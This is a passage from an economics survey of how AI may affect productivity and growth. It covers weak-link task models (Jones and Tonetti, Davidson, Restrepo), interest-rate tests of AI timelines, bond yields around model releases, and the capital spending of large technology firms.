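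Later experiments haven't changed the average saving much. Arnon lists seven studies with gains from about 10% to 55%, averaging around 25%. In one from 2025, software developers with Copilot completed 26% more tasks, about half the effect that Peng and colleagues found on a single programming exercise. In another, management consultants with GPT-4 worked 25% faster and completed 12% more tasks. But experiments take a long time to run and publish, so even recent papers tend to describe old tools.

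People using newer systems report larger savings. Technical workers in METR's survey reported gains equivalent to saving 29% to 50% of their time, though AI is unusually good at their kind of work.

The highest estimate from newer data is 0.7 to 1.8 points of productivity growth a year. According to the blog post *AI Economics* (2026), Anthropic reached it in its Economic Index by applying the same accounting framework to records of how people use its Claude models. Usage data show what people actually do with current systems, but they favour high estimates because people bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well. Anthropic also sells Claude, so it has an interest in a high estimate. Acemoglu's distinction between easy and hard tasks is relevant again, because usage data omit the tasks nobody brings to an AI system.

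AI adoption has clearly risen since the 2019 figure that Acemoglu cites. Alexander Bick and colleagues found that 26.4% of US workers used generative AI at work in the second half of 2024, and that it had spread somewhat faster than earlier technologies. This doesn't contradict Acemoglu's 4.6%, because such a survey counts a worker as a user even if they use AI for only one task once a week. Arnon also finds that employment in jobs AI could do entirely was 0.75% lower in 2024 than in 2021. Those jobs make up only about 1% of the total, and he treats the evidence as only suggestive.

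Productivity statistics can't yet show which estimate is right. Arnon projects that AI will add less than a tenth of a percentage point to growth in 2027, too little to distinguish from ordinary year-to-year variation. Aghion and Bunel's estimated effect of 0.68 points would be easier to detect, but they expect a delay while firms reorganise, as happened with electricity. A few more years of ordinary growth would therefore be only weak evidence against their estimate.

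## Weak-link growth models from Aghion to Jones and Tonetti

Acemoglu could ignore how easily one task substitutes for another because he considered only small cost savings. That simplification fails once machines do some tasks for almost nothing, and growth then depends heavily on the tasks they can't yet do. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones presented a model of this situation in 2017 that covers the automation of both research and production. Most later work on weak links builds on it.

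### Endless automation at a steady growth rate

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, point out that in the 2017 model neither machines nor people ever get better at a given task. All growth comes from machines taking over more tasks, at a pace the model takes as given. The people who did those tasks move to the remaining ones, so more work goes into each. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks every year, and the elasticity between tasks is σ (below one), output per person eventually grows at the rate

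x / (1 − σ)

With an elasticity of 0.5 and 1% of the remaining tasks automated each year, growth is 2% a year, about the long-run rate in the United States. After a century, people would be doing only 37% of the tasks they do today, but growth would still be 2%. Capital's share of income would also stabilize. Capital would earn income from more and more tasks, but this would be offset by the output of each automated task becoming cheaper relative to human work.

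Steady growth therefore requires a steady pace of automation and enough saving to keep supplying machines for newly automated tasks. If automation stops while some essential tasks still need people, growth fades.

A singularity becomes possible when no essential task still requires humans. If machines do everything in production, output is proportional to capital, and the growth rate keeps rising as long as technology improves, as in Nordhaus's model. If machines also do all the research, each increase in output speeds up technological progress, and output can become infinite in a finite time.

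The EA-origin models' condition for acceleration, b + λ/β > 1, treats b as fixed, where b is the response of output to everything that investment can produce. But when tasks are poor substitutes for one another, b falls as the number of machines grows, because what machines produce becomes abundant and the scarce human tasks limit total output. An economy could therefore satisfy the condition today and fail it later unless automation keeps raising b.

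Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu extended the model in 2024 by letting machines improve at the tasks they already do. Better machines lower capital's share of income while further automation raises it, so steady growth is again possible even when automation is far from complete.

### What free software would add

The effect of a weak link is easiest to see in a one-off calculation. Suppose some tasks account for a share s of total costs and machines become infinitely productive at them, while the amount done of every other task stays the same. Jones and Tonetti show that output is multiplied by

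(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

At an elasticity of 0.5 the exponent is one, so output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). This case works like a job made of several steps in sequence. If a step that takes 30% of the time becomes instant, the job takes 70% as long, and a team can finish 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as many jobs in the same time.

| Share of costs that becomes free | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
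|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 30% | 1.17 times | 1.43 times | 2.9 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so infinitely good software would make the country only about 2% richer at an elasticity of 0.5. The middle column also shows that most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks. Going from 90% to 99% of tasks automated raises the gain from tenfold to a hundredfold, and automating all of them removes the limit on output in the formula.

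Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. Workers receive about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive tasks. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, making that third of the economy infinitely productive would raise GDP by less than 20%.

That result assumes the rest of the economy stays fixed, so the displaced office workers do nothing. If they moved into the remaining human tasks and doubled the work done there, the same assumptions would give a gain of about 48%. At an elasticity of 0.5, the gain would be 100% instead of 50%. Former accountants may not make good electricians, so the full effect is unlikely, at least at first. But automating a third of the economy's work also frees the people who did it, so the headline figure is too low for anything beyond the short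 run.

### Measuring past automation

Unlike the 2017 version, the full Jones and Tonetti model lets machines and people get better at tasks. Since the switch to a machine saves nothing by itself, productivity growth splits into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

The baseline includes people getting better at their tasks and any other source of progress. In US private business from 1950 to 2023, TFP grew 1.2% a year. Jones and Tonetti estimate a baseline of at most −0.1% a year, so the machines' faster improvement accounts for all the growth. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and in the computer industry the gap was at least 9.5 points.

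Improvement of this kind matters only if machines keep taking on new tasks. If no new tasks had been automated after 1950, but machines and people had improved as they actually did, private-sector productivity growth would have been 87% lower. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of all tasks, but the other two thirds would have limited output.

To get these numbers, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what share of tasks machines did in each decade, which no official statistics record. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks for each sector and to estimate how far each was automated in a given year. They call this step "heroic". The resulting shares for private business are 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

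The estimates are very sensitive to this step. If the true rate of automation were half as high, the lower bound on the machines' advantage in private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the data would no longer show that machines improve much faster than people. The two economists report this test themselves. They plan to repeat the ChatGPT exercise many times, which would show how consistent its answers are, but not whether they are right.

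They also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks where labour costs are highest. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as long calculations, are easy for machines, and vice versa. The assumption is plausible for computers and can be tested.

The paper is still a preliminary draft, and its numbers have changed. The machines' advantage across sectors was 5 points or more in a February abstract, posted as Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), but is 3 in the 29 March version. The newer figure lowers the extra gain from improving machines from about 0.6%, as given in the earlier discussion of Acemoglu, to about 0.4%. In the same month's talk, summarised in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), the two economists attributed around half of past growth to automation.

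### Growth paths to 2075

For their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti add the feedback loop between output and research from Davidson's report, and extend it so that better machines also take over more tasks. They set the returns to research at one third, almost the same value that Erdil and Besiroglu took from the same line of work. So the slow growth in their results doesn't come from a more pessimistic assumption about how hard ideas are to find.

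They run the model with machines improving at the rate seen across private business, and again at the rate seen in the computer industry.

| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in computers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of income per person in 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Income compared with steady 2% growth | 13% higher in 2060 | about 2.4 times as high in 2040 |
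| If machines eventually do every task | growth explodes after 2100 | income becomes infinite before 2060 |

They also vary how much work is eventually automated. Machines may do every task, people may keep 3% of tasks forever, or the human share may shrink towards zero without reaching it. In the 3% case, growth rises for a long time and then falls back towards 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve at their work. Their examples of tasks people might keep are calming an elderly patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class.

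If machines improve at the private-business rate, the three endings look the same for the next 75 years. If this version is correct, we could not use data from the coming decades to learn whether people will always do some tasks, and the answer would matter little to anyone alive today.

The computer version is much closer to the EA-origin forecasts, although its 9.6% growth in 2040 is still far below Davidson's 30%. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2%, but actual US growth has stayed near its historical average since then. If machines everywhere began in 2026 to improve like computers, the whole path would shift about six years later, and income would become infinite in the 2060s.

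Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the two camps' disagreement largely to weak links. AI researchers and company heads expect a large effect on growth within decades or even years, while the version of the paper he discusses has output only 4% higher by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) cites 13% growth by 2040 for the fastest scenario, compared with 9.6% in the March version. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

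### Elasticity, speed and the feedback loop

Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the whole loop in one number, Φ. If Φ is above one, growth explodes. If it is below one, growth settles at a steady rate, which gets very high as Φ approaches one. A rough formula connects it to the data:

Φ ≈ (human improvement + x / (1 − σ)) / current growth of total output

They set human improvement at 0.5% a year and current growth at 3%. Putting other elasticities into the formula gives the following values.

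| Elasticity between tasks | 1.7% of remaining tasks automated a year | 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 1.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.98 | 2.07 |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 2.83 |

Their more exact figures for the middle row are 0.95 and 2.06. At 0.95, growth would eventually reach 19% a year, which is surprisingly high for the scenario in which AI only continues past patterns, but the economy would take too long to get there for this to matter this century. Even at 2.06, the explosion takes about 40 years, compared with 23 in a simplified one-equation version of the model.

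The elasticity matters less than the table suggests, because the estimates of the elasticity and the speed of automation together have to fit past growth. With 1.7% of remaining tasks automated a year and an elasticity of 0.5, automation alone should have raised the economy's labour productivity by 3.4% a year, but Jones and Tonetti measure only 2.3%. The baseline would then have to be −0.9%, as if people had been getting steadily worse at their jobs or the economy worse organised. At an elasticity of 0.7 it would be about −3.4%, which is hard to believe. Either the elasticity is low or ChatGPT overstated past automation, and in both cases x/(1 − σ) can't have been much above 2.3% a year.

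Past growth therefore limits how fast the "continuation" scenario can accelerate, even for someone who rejects an elasticity of 0.3, but it is very weak evidence about the speed of future automation. In the simple 2017 model with an elasticity of 0.3, growth of 30% a year would require machines to take over about 17% of the remaining human tasks every year, ten times the historical rate. The number of tasks that people do would halve in less than four years. Machines would also have to multiply or improve fast enough to keep up, or they would become the scarce input. Such growth is still possible with weak links, but it depends on how quickly AI can take over nearly all kinds of work.

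Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) makes the same argument for a wider audience. He writes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. The published version, *AI and Our Economic Future*, adds that we each have access to 100 million times more transistors than people did in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive. Jones still thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will speed up growth.

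Jones also expects weak links to delay large gains until AI can do nearly everything, but thinks one broken link can be enough for a disaster. Slow growth is therefore not evidence that AI systems are safe. For example, an AI system that was superhuman only at software engineering might add little to GDP, but a criminal could use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### Davidson and his co-authors reply

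Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model research as taking place in several connected fields instead of one. Progress in one field makes research in the others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops, one technological and one economic, are together stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. Halperin and another co-author, Anton Korinek, are academic economists.

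A made-up example with two fields shows why the connections matter. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency lets AI do enough extra research to produce another 0.7 of a doubling in software, and the same figure for chips is 0.2. Progress in software alone would slow down, because each round is smaller than the one before. But suppose a doubling in either field also produces half a doubling in the other. Growth explodes if the product of these cross effects, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, exceeds (1 − 0.7) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.24. The combined system just passes this threshold, even though neither field comes close by itself. A study that measures only the feedback within software, as Cunningham and colleagues did, could therefore find it too weak and still be compatible with explosive growth.

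In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors. A singularity follows within six years. Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario takes about 40 years and requires automating practically everything.

According to Davidson and colleagues, bottlenecks don't overturn this result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. This fits the 2017 model, in which a rapidly shrinking set of human tasks can support rapid growth at any elasticity. Because the conclusion depends on the pace of automation, someone who doubts that AI will soon do all software research, or that it will keep rapidly taking over tasks elsewhere, can accept the mathematics and still expect ordinary growth.

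Jones and Tonetti had responded to an earlier draft from 2025 in only one sentence. They group it with Davidson's report, Erdil and Besiroglu's review and *GATE* as works that highlight theoretical possibilities, and say their own contribution is to measure automation and its effects with industry data. This distinction is fair, although their industry data end in 2023 at the latest, before AI could do much research.

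Ord gives a more technical response. He expects the acceleration to end when developers can't shorten the cycles of the feedback loop any further, because training models and building chip factories take time however good the ideas are. But he also thinks the model could be too conservative. It measures software progress by efficiency, the number of AI workers a given stock of computers can run, and leaves out the possibility that those workers become cleverer. On his reading, the model describes a "labour explosion", which may be a lower bound on what could happen.

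In their literature survey, Trammell and Korinek put more weight on automating production than on automating research. Fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would raise growth dramatically in every framework they consider. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone. The small amount of automation outside software in the six-year simulation could therefore be more important than it looks.

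### Growth after full automation

Yale economist Pascual Restrepo begins his 2025 paper *We Won't Be Missed* where most of these arguments end, by assuming that AI can do any human task if it has enough computing power. He then asks what happens to growth and wages.

The amount of a task that gets done, X, is the sum of two parts:

X = L + Q / α

Here L is the human labour spent on the task, Q is the computing power, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human work. Bara (2025) explains in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* that Restrepo calls a task a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires either the amount of the task done or its value to grow without limit. In the model, computers eventually do all the bottleneck work. People may keep some other jobs, but the economy can grow without them.

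Growth then comes to depend on computing power. Restrepo assumes that doubling the amount of every task doubles output, so when computers do all the essential tasks, doubling computing power doubles output. An economy whose computing power grew by 20% a year would eventually grow at the same rate. Chips, energy and the money to pay for them would limit growth, and the number of workers would hardly matter.

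Wages settle at the cost of the computing power that could do the same work, since no employer would pay a person more. A worker can still earn a decent living if this cost is high. But computing power keeps growing while the number of people doesn't, so labour's share of GDP falls towards zero.

Bara instead assumes that some essential physical tasks cannot be automated. If the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work is exactly one, labour then keeps a fixed share of income forever. In a numerical example, computers do all cognitive work after about 12 years and all physical work after 92. These dates mean very little, because the example covers only half a million workers and treats an estimate of the world's computing power per second as a yearly total. Correcting the computing figure alone would bring full physical automation forward from 92 years to about six.

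If the elasticity is below one, as in the other weak-link models, the change is more extreme than Bara's. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation with 3% of tasks left to people, capital's share of income eventually falls to zero and workers receive nearly everything, because only their work is still scarce. Workers could receive almost all of the income or almost none of it, depending on whether a few per cent of essential tasks resist automation.

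### Evidence of bottlenecks

Jones and Tonetti's main evidence is the income that US businesses earn from computers. It rose from about 3.7% of private-sector output to 4.3% in the boom of the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%. Computing power grew enormously over the same years, but its price fell even faster, as we would expect if computing and other inputs are poor substitutes.

The evidence from software is less clear. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, report that income from software-related assets has been rising. In a preliminary draft, they attribute roughly half of US labour productivity growth to the production and use of software, though the industries that make it are about 6% of the non-farm economy. Much computing has also moved to the cloud, where national accounts record it as a running cost of the firm that rents it, and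 this could explain part of the fall in the computer share.

More direct evidence comes from a 2026 study of programmers by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity far more than software releases. Writing code is only one step in producing software, and someone still has to decide what to build, test it and get it to users. If AI speeds up only the coding, the other steps limit total output, much as the formula 1/(1 − s) implies. But some of the extra coding may have had little value, in which case the study overstates how much AI improved even that step.

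The evidence from science is similar. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a finding by Hao and colleagues that natural scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, while the range of topics under study has narrowed by 4.6%. Some of the threefold difference may arise because productive scientists adopt AI sooner. In drug research, AI has helped most with moderately novel drugs and in firms with enough expertise to reject its false leads, so human judgement seems to be the scarce input there.

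Bazzichi and colleagues' own model has a different bottleneck, which is competition. AI makes it easier to combine distant ideas, but it also helps rivals do the same, so a successful innovator keeps its monopoly for less time. Beyond a certain level of automation, firms in the model may turn from radical research to small, safe improvements. Automating more research could then reduce novelty, even if no single task held research back.

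None of these studies shows how long a bottleneck will last. Bontadini and colleagues consider their estimates consistent with weak links, but also with firms having invested too little in reorganising their work around AI. The gap between coding and releases fits either explanation, but the two lead to different forecasts. A company can redesign how it tests and approves software within a few years, and more of the faster coding would then turn into finished products. But if the bottleneck is a task that AI can't do, it will limit output for as long as AI can't do it.

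### How well economists know the elasticity

Nobody has directly measured the elasticity between tasks for the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti infer it from studies of the elasticity between capital and labour, which Nordhaus also needed. In their model, the capital-labour elasticity must be higher than the elasticity between tasks, because firms can respond to expensive labour by automating more tasks as well as by changing how much they do of each. Estimates of the capital-labour elasticity therefore set an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks.

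| Source | Elasticity between capital and labour |
|---|---|
| Gechert and colleagues (2022), analysis of many earlier studies | 0.3 |
| Young (2025) | 0.4–0.5 |
| Oberfield and Raval (2021) | 0.5–0.7 |

Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3 and test values from 0.1 to 0.5. Acemoglu uses about 0.5 for the same quantity and *GATE* about 0.6, so all of these models contain weak links. The studies in the table support a value below one fairly well but don't narrow it further, since an upper limit of 0.7 allows any lower value.

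Uncertainty about the elasticity of substitution hardly matters for small changes. Making 2% of the economy free raises output by 0.9% at an elasticity of 0.3 and by 4.8% at 0.7. Making 90% of it free multiplies output by 2.7 at an elasticity of 0.3 and by 215 at 0.7, so the evidence is weakest for the large changes that the two sides disagree about.

Like Nordhaus's estimates, these come from an economy in which people still do much of the work, but the formula assumes that the elasticity stays constant until almost no human tasks are left. The elasticity could fall if the last human tasks are ones nobody will do without, such as care for the very old. It could rise if people switched from expensive human services to cheap automated ones once these were good enough.

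Jones and Tonetti's fixed list of tasks raises a similar difficulty. They treat new technology as a new way of doing an old task, so a satellite-guided tractor is another way to till the soil. If their model added new tasks instead, each would be a new weak link and could lower output, which makes little sense for something people choose to adopt. They tried a version in which new goods are valuable in themselves, and say that many of its predictions were the same. But new products may let consumers get around a bottleneck that a fixed list of tasks would treat as unavoidable.

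## What interest rates and AI investment imply

The growth models depend on numbers that nobody can observe yet, such as how fast machines will take over the remaining human tasks. Investors and company managers have money at stake on these questions, so some economists work backwards from prices and spending to what they must expect. The results don't follow the usual division between mainstream and effective-altruist work. The interest-rate argument that Chow and colleagues first posted on the EA Forum points towards long timelines. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), by a Wharton finance professor and a co-author at the investment firm Point72, finds that technology companies are spending as if a large productivity boom has already begun.

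### Why expected riches should raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, work out how far real interest rates (rates after subtracting expected inflation) should rise if people save less because they expect AI to make them rich or cause human extinction. When fewer people are willing to lend, borrowers have to offer higher rates. They count AI as transformative if it pushes world growth above 30% a year, the threshold Davidson uses, or causes human extinction.

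The formula behind the argument is the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + γ × g

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth of consumption per person over the same period. Impatience, ρ, is the rate at which people discount the future simply because it comes later, plus the yearly chance that they won't live to see it. Risk aversion, γ, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. At γ = 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich.

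With γ = 1 and ρ = 1%, growth of 1% a year gives an interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. These figures assume that everyone is certain about growth. If investors instead see a 20% chance that 30% growth will start in 20 years, and otherwise expect 1% a year throughout, what should a 30-year bond yield?

Putting average growth into the rule gives 3.8%, which is too high, because a bond's price depends on the average value of the dollar it pays and not on average growth. In the explosive case, people are 16.8 times as rich by year 30 and hardly need the money. Otherwise they are 1.35 times as rich. Compared with a dollar today, the bond's dollar is worth on average

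0.2 × (1/16.8) + 0.8 × (1/1.35) = 0.61

Discounting this for 30 years of impatience gives 0.45, so a bond that pays a dollar after 30 years costs 45 cents and yields 2.7% a year. Other probabilities give the following rates.

| Chance of 30% growth from year 20 | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 4.1% |
| 80% | 6.6% |
| 100% | 11.0% |

A 20% chance of extinction within the 30 years would give a rate of 2.8%, almost the same as a 20% chance of explosive growth, because the payment would be worth nothing after extinction and almost nothing after explosive growth. The table also shows that a small probability has little effect on the rate. Davidson's 30% chance of explosive growth by 2100 could have almost no effect on the rate of a 30-year bond if most of that probability falls after the bond matures. Cotra's original estimate of 50%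 by 2050 should have a noticeable effect.

### The evidence on growth and interest rates

Economists disagree about whether growth and real interest rates move together in practice. Several earlier studies found a modest or even negative relationship. Chow and colleagues attribute this partly to poor measurement. Most bonds pay a fixed sum of money, so researchers have to subtract expected inflation to get the real rate, and they have usually estimated it from past inflation. In September 2023, that method would have put expected US inflation at 3.7%, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%.

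The three economists use two better measures of real interest rates. One is the yield on inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, from countries including the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. The other subtracts forecasters' ten-year inflation predictions from ordinary bond yields, using surveys from 89 countries and adjusting for the risk that a government defaults. On both measures, real rates are higher where forecasters expect faster growth, and they rise when expected growth rises. High real rates also tend to precede faster actual growth over the next ten years. To check that growth expectations cause the higher rates, the economists look at bursts of valuable patents, which raise expected growth for reasons unrelated to the bond market. They find the same effect.

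They also use bonds with maturities of ten years or more, because short-run effects fade over longer periods. Over a year or two, a central bank that raises interest rates slows the economy, so high rates go with low growth.

The evidence supports the sign of the relationship better than its size. Countries' expected growth rates differ by only a few percentage points, so applying the result to 30% growth means extrapolating far beyond the data. The long-horizon comparisons also contain fewer independent observations than they seem to, as the three economists acknowledge. British data starting in 1985 are too short to contain two full 20-year periods that don't overlap.

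The original essay, *AGI and the EMH* (2023), argues that because real interest rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low, either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come. (The EMH, or efficient market hypothesis, is the theory that prices already reflect what investors can know.) Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who wrote the essay, lean towards trusting the market, and think prices most clearly contradict timelines of under ten years.

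### Why low rates might not mean distant AI

One objection is that bond traders may know very little about AI. Chow and colleagues reply that interest rates can still reflect what is coming as long as some investors look ahead, even if most people are unaware of it. Anyone confident that rates will rise can profit by selling long-term bonds now. But this bet can lose money for years before it pays off, and a trader who expects extinction can profit only if other investors become frightened before it happens. Trusting the market is a reasonable prior about investors, but it doesn't follow from the Ramsey rule.

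Uncertainty also lowers interest rates. If AI might make people much richer or somewhat poorer, they save more in case they end up poorer. A wider spread of outcomes can therefore cancel the effect of higher average growth on rates, and the 2023 paper includes a term for this.

Another objection is that economic growth "is not really one thing", as Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) puts it. If AI only made existing goods abundant, an extra dollar would soon matter little. But AI could also bring new things to buy, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, and people might save eagerly to afford them. Philip Trammell has shown formally that new goods can keep the value of an extra dollar high forever. Chow and colleagues accept this exception, and a similar one for people who care only about being richer than their neighbours. In both cases,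 the prospect of extinction would still raise rates.

The effect on interest rates also depends on who gets rich. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that households' wealth when the technology arrives determines how much AI labour they control, and finds that interest rates rise substantially beforehand. A year later, Maresca reached the opposite result with a different model. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. In that model, the gains go to shareholders, while bondholders may expect to lose their wages to machines and so want to save more. This seems the most serious challenge to the argument, because a very unequal transition is easy to imagine.

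### Real yields in 2026

Real interest rates are no longer low. The US 30-year inflation-linked yield was 2.7% in May 2026, the figure Wachter and Wachter use. By August it was near an 18-year high, according to Robertson's Reuters article *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026), and above 3%, according to Zhitong Finance.

Under the earlier example's assumptions, a yield of 3% implies a 27% chance of explosive growth from year 20. But if the normal rate without AI is 2.5% instead of 2%, the implied chance falls to 15%. Nobody knows the normal rate that precisely. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe a debate among Federal Reserve policymakers about how AI is affecting that rate, and one governor argued in 2025 that tariffs and other fiscal policies were pushing it down strongly.

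AI could also be raising interest rates even if no one expects to be rich. Robertson connects the surge with heavy bond sales by AI companies and governments. Large technology companies have issued more than $300 billion of bonds, according to Asia Business Daily's *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh, "Driving Up Long-Term Rates"*, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas compares the effect to an increase of over 10% in the supply of long-term government debt. Halperin apparently doesn't read recent yields as a sign of transformative AI. In a March 2026 interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), he discusses why Silicon Valley's growth expectations aren't showing up in interest rates yet. The rise since then weakens the original evidence for long timelines but isn't much evidence for short ones. The same caution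 applies to the ten-year rate in Stanford's tracker.

### What happens to yields when a new model comes out

Measuring how interest rates change around AI news avoids having to know the normal rate. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, study US government bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If releases make investors expect riches or extinction sooner, yields should rise.

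Yields fell instead, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities. The drop began a couple of weeks before the release, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks afterwards. To test whether this could be chance, the two economists compared the falls with changes around 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. In windows of 15 trading days on either side of each date, few of the random sets showed falls as large as the real ones. With 30 days on either side, the result is no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing many bonds at once.

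They then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. For 17 releases, the median forecast date for general AI moved earlier around the time of the release, and for the other 13 it moved later. The falls in yields are concentrated in the group of 17. Leaving out any single release makes little difference, and the pattern remains for long-term bonds after controlling for economic surprises, market volatility and the tone of the news.

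In the simplest model, with risk aversion of two, the average release lowered expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, which lowers interest rates by 0.098 points under the Ramsey rule. Alternatively, each release lowered the yearly chance of either extinction or an end to scarcity by 0.098 points. Together, 30 releases would have lowered expected annual growth by about 1.5 points, which is hard to believe when the news was mostly of better AI.

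Andrews and Farboodi therefore consider other explanations. Gains may go to shareholders while the people who hold bonds expect to be poorer, as in Maresca's later model. Wealthy households save much of what they gain and may put some of it into bonds. Investors may also think that faster growth would make US government debt safer. That last explanation looks doubtful because the price of insurance against a US default hardly moved around the releases.

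None of these easily explains why yields didn't rise when AI seemed to be coming more slowly. The two economists suggest that even the disappointing releases were good news in other respects. Forecasters' probability of human-level AI by 2040 rose slightly on average around those dates too. The study is decent evidence that investors respond to AI progress, but it doesn't show what they expect from it. It also makes the interest-rate test harder to use, because if good AI news lowers yields, low yields alone don't show that investors expect AI to arrive late.

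### What five companies would have to believe

Wachter and Wachter start from the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, most of which now goes on data centres and chips.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, $ billion | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Compared with US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

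At its peak in the late 1990s, investment in telecommunications reached about 1.5% of GDP.

Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Output in the AI sector is

Y = z^(1−α) × K^α

where K is its capital, z its productivity and α is one third. A company that wants to maximise profit keeps adding data centres until the next one would only just cover wear and the return investors require. If z doubles, that point comes at twice as much capital. So the growth in capital that companies choose reveals the growth in productivity they believe in, provided the required return hasn't changed.

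The calculation takes three steps:

1. Before the boom, the companies were only replacing equipment as it wore out. If a quarter wears out each year, spending of $155 billion implies a stock of $620 billion.
2. From 2024 to 2027 they spend $2,452 billion. This has to enlarge the stock m times, and also replace a year's wear on the old stock and three years' wear on the new one.
3. Setting 2,452 equal to 620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 0.75m) gives m = 2.69.

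The companies are therefore behaving as if AI-sector productivity had risen about 2.7 times. The 2027 spending figure is the economists' estimate, since no company has published formal guidance for that year. If spending stayed at its 2026 level, m would be 2.4 instead of 2.7, so the result doesn't depend heavily on that estimate.

A 2.7-fold increase in the AI sector adds only about 5% to GDP, because the sector began as about 3% of the economy. To get larger gains, Wachter and Wachter allow for up to two more booms of the same size, each with a 50% chance.

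| Scenario | Extra booms | Probability | Addition to GDP by 2030 | AI share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The investment data directly support only the moderate scenario. The two economists chose 50% because it expresses maximum uncertainty, and they defend it by citing the wide range of AI timelines. Windfall Trust's newsletter *Brief #13* recommends the moderate scenario as the most useful for decisions and treats the others as unlikely extremes, though they have a combined probability of 75% in the model.

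Wachter and Wachter describe even the moderate gain as an order of magnitude above task-based estimates, but they are comparing it with Acemoglu's figure for productivity. The moderate gain is closer to five times his GDP estimate of about 1%, and it is smaller than Aghion and Bunel's task-based gain of 6.8%. The "singularity" scenario adds about 8 points a year to growth, far short of Davidson's 30%. It also falls short of the growth predicted by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and reaching that would take roughly one more boom.

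They use share prices to infer a 4% chance of another boom in each year after 2030. They assume that investors require a real return of 8%. Dividends on the S&P 500 are about 1% of its price, so dividends have to grow by about 7% a year. The whole economy also approaches that growth rate once AI dominates it. This inference is much less reliable than the calculation from spending. American companies also return a lot of cash by buying back their own shares, which raises dividends per share without increasing total output.

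Another weakness of the larger scenarios is that the model adds AI output to all other output, so a dollar's worth of one can always replace a dollar's worth of the other. The model therefore has no weak links of the kind Jones and Tonetti describe. This matters little while AI is a small part of the economy, but a good deal when AI produces 39% of output. The two economists recognise that the sectors may depend on each other, and say that their uncertainty about further booms allows for this.

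### A boom, a bubble or a race

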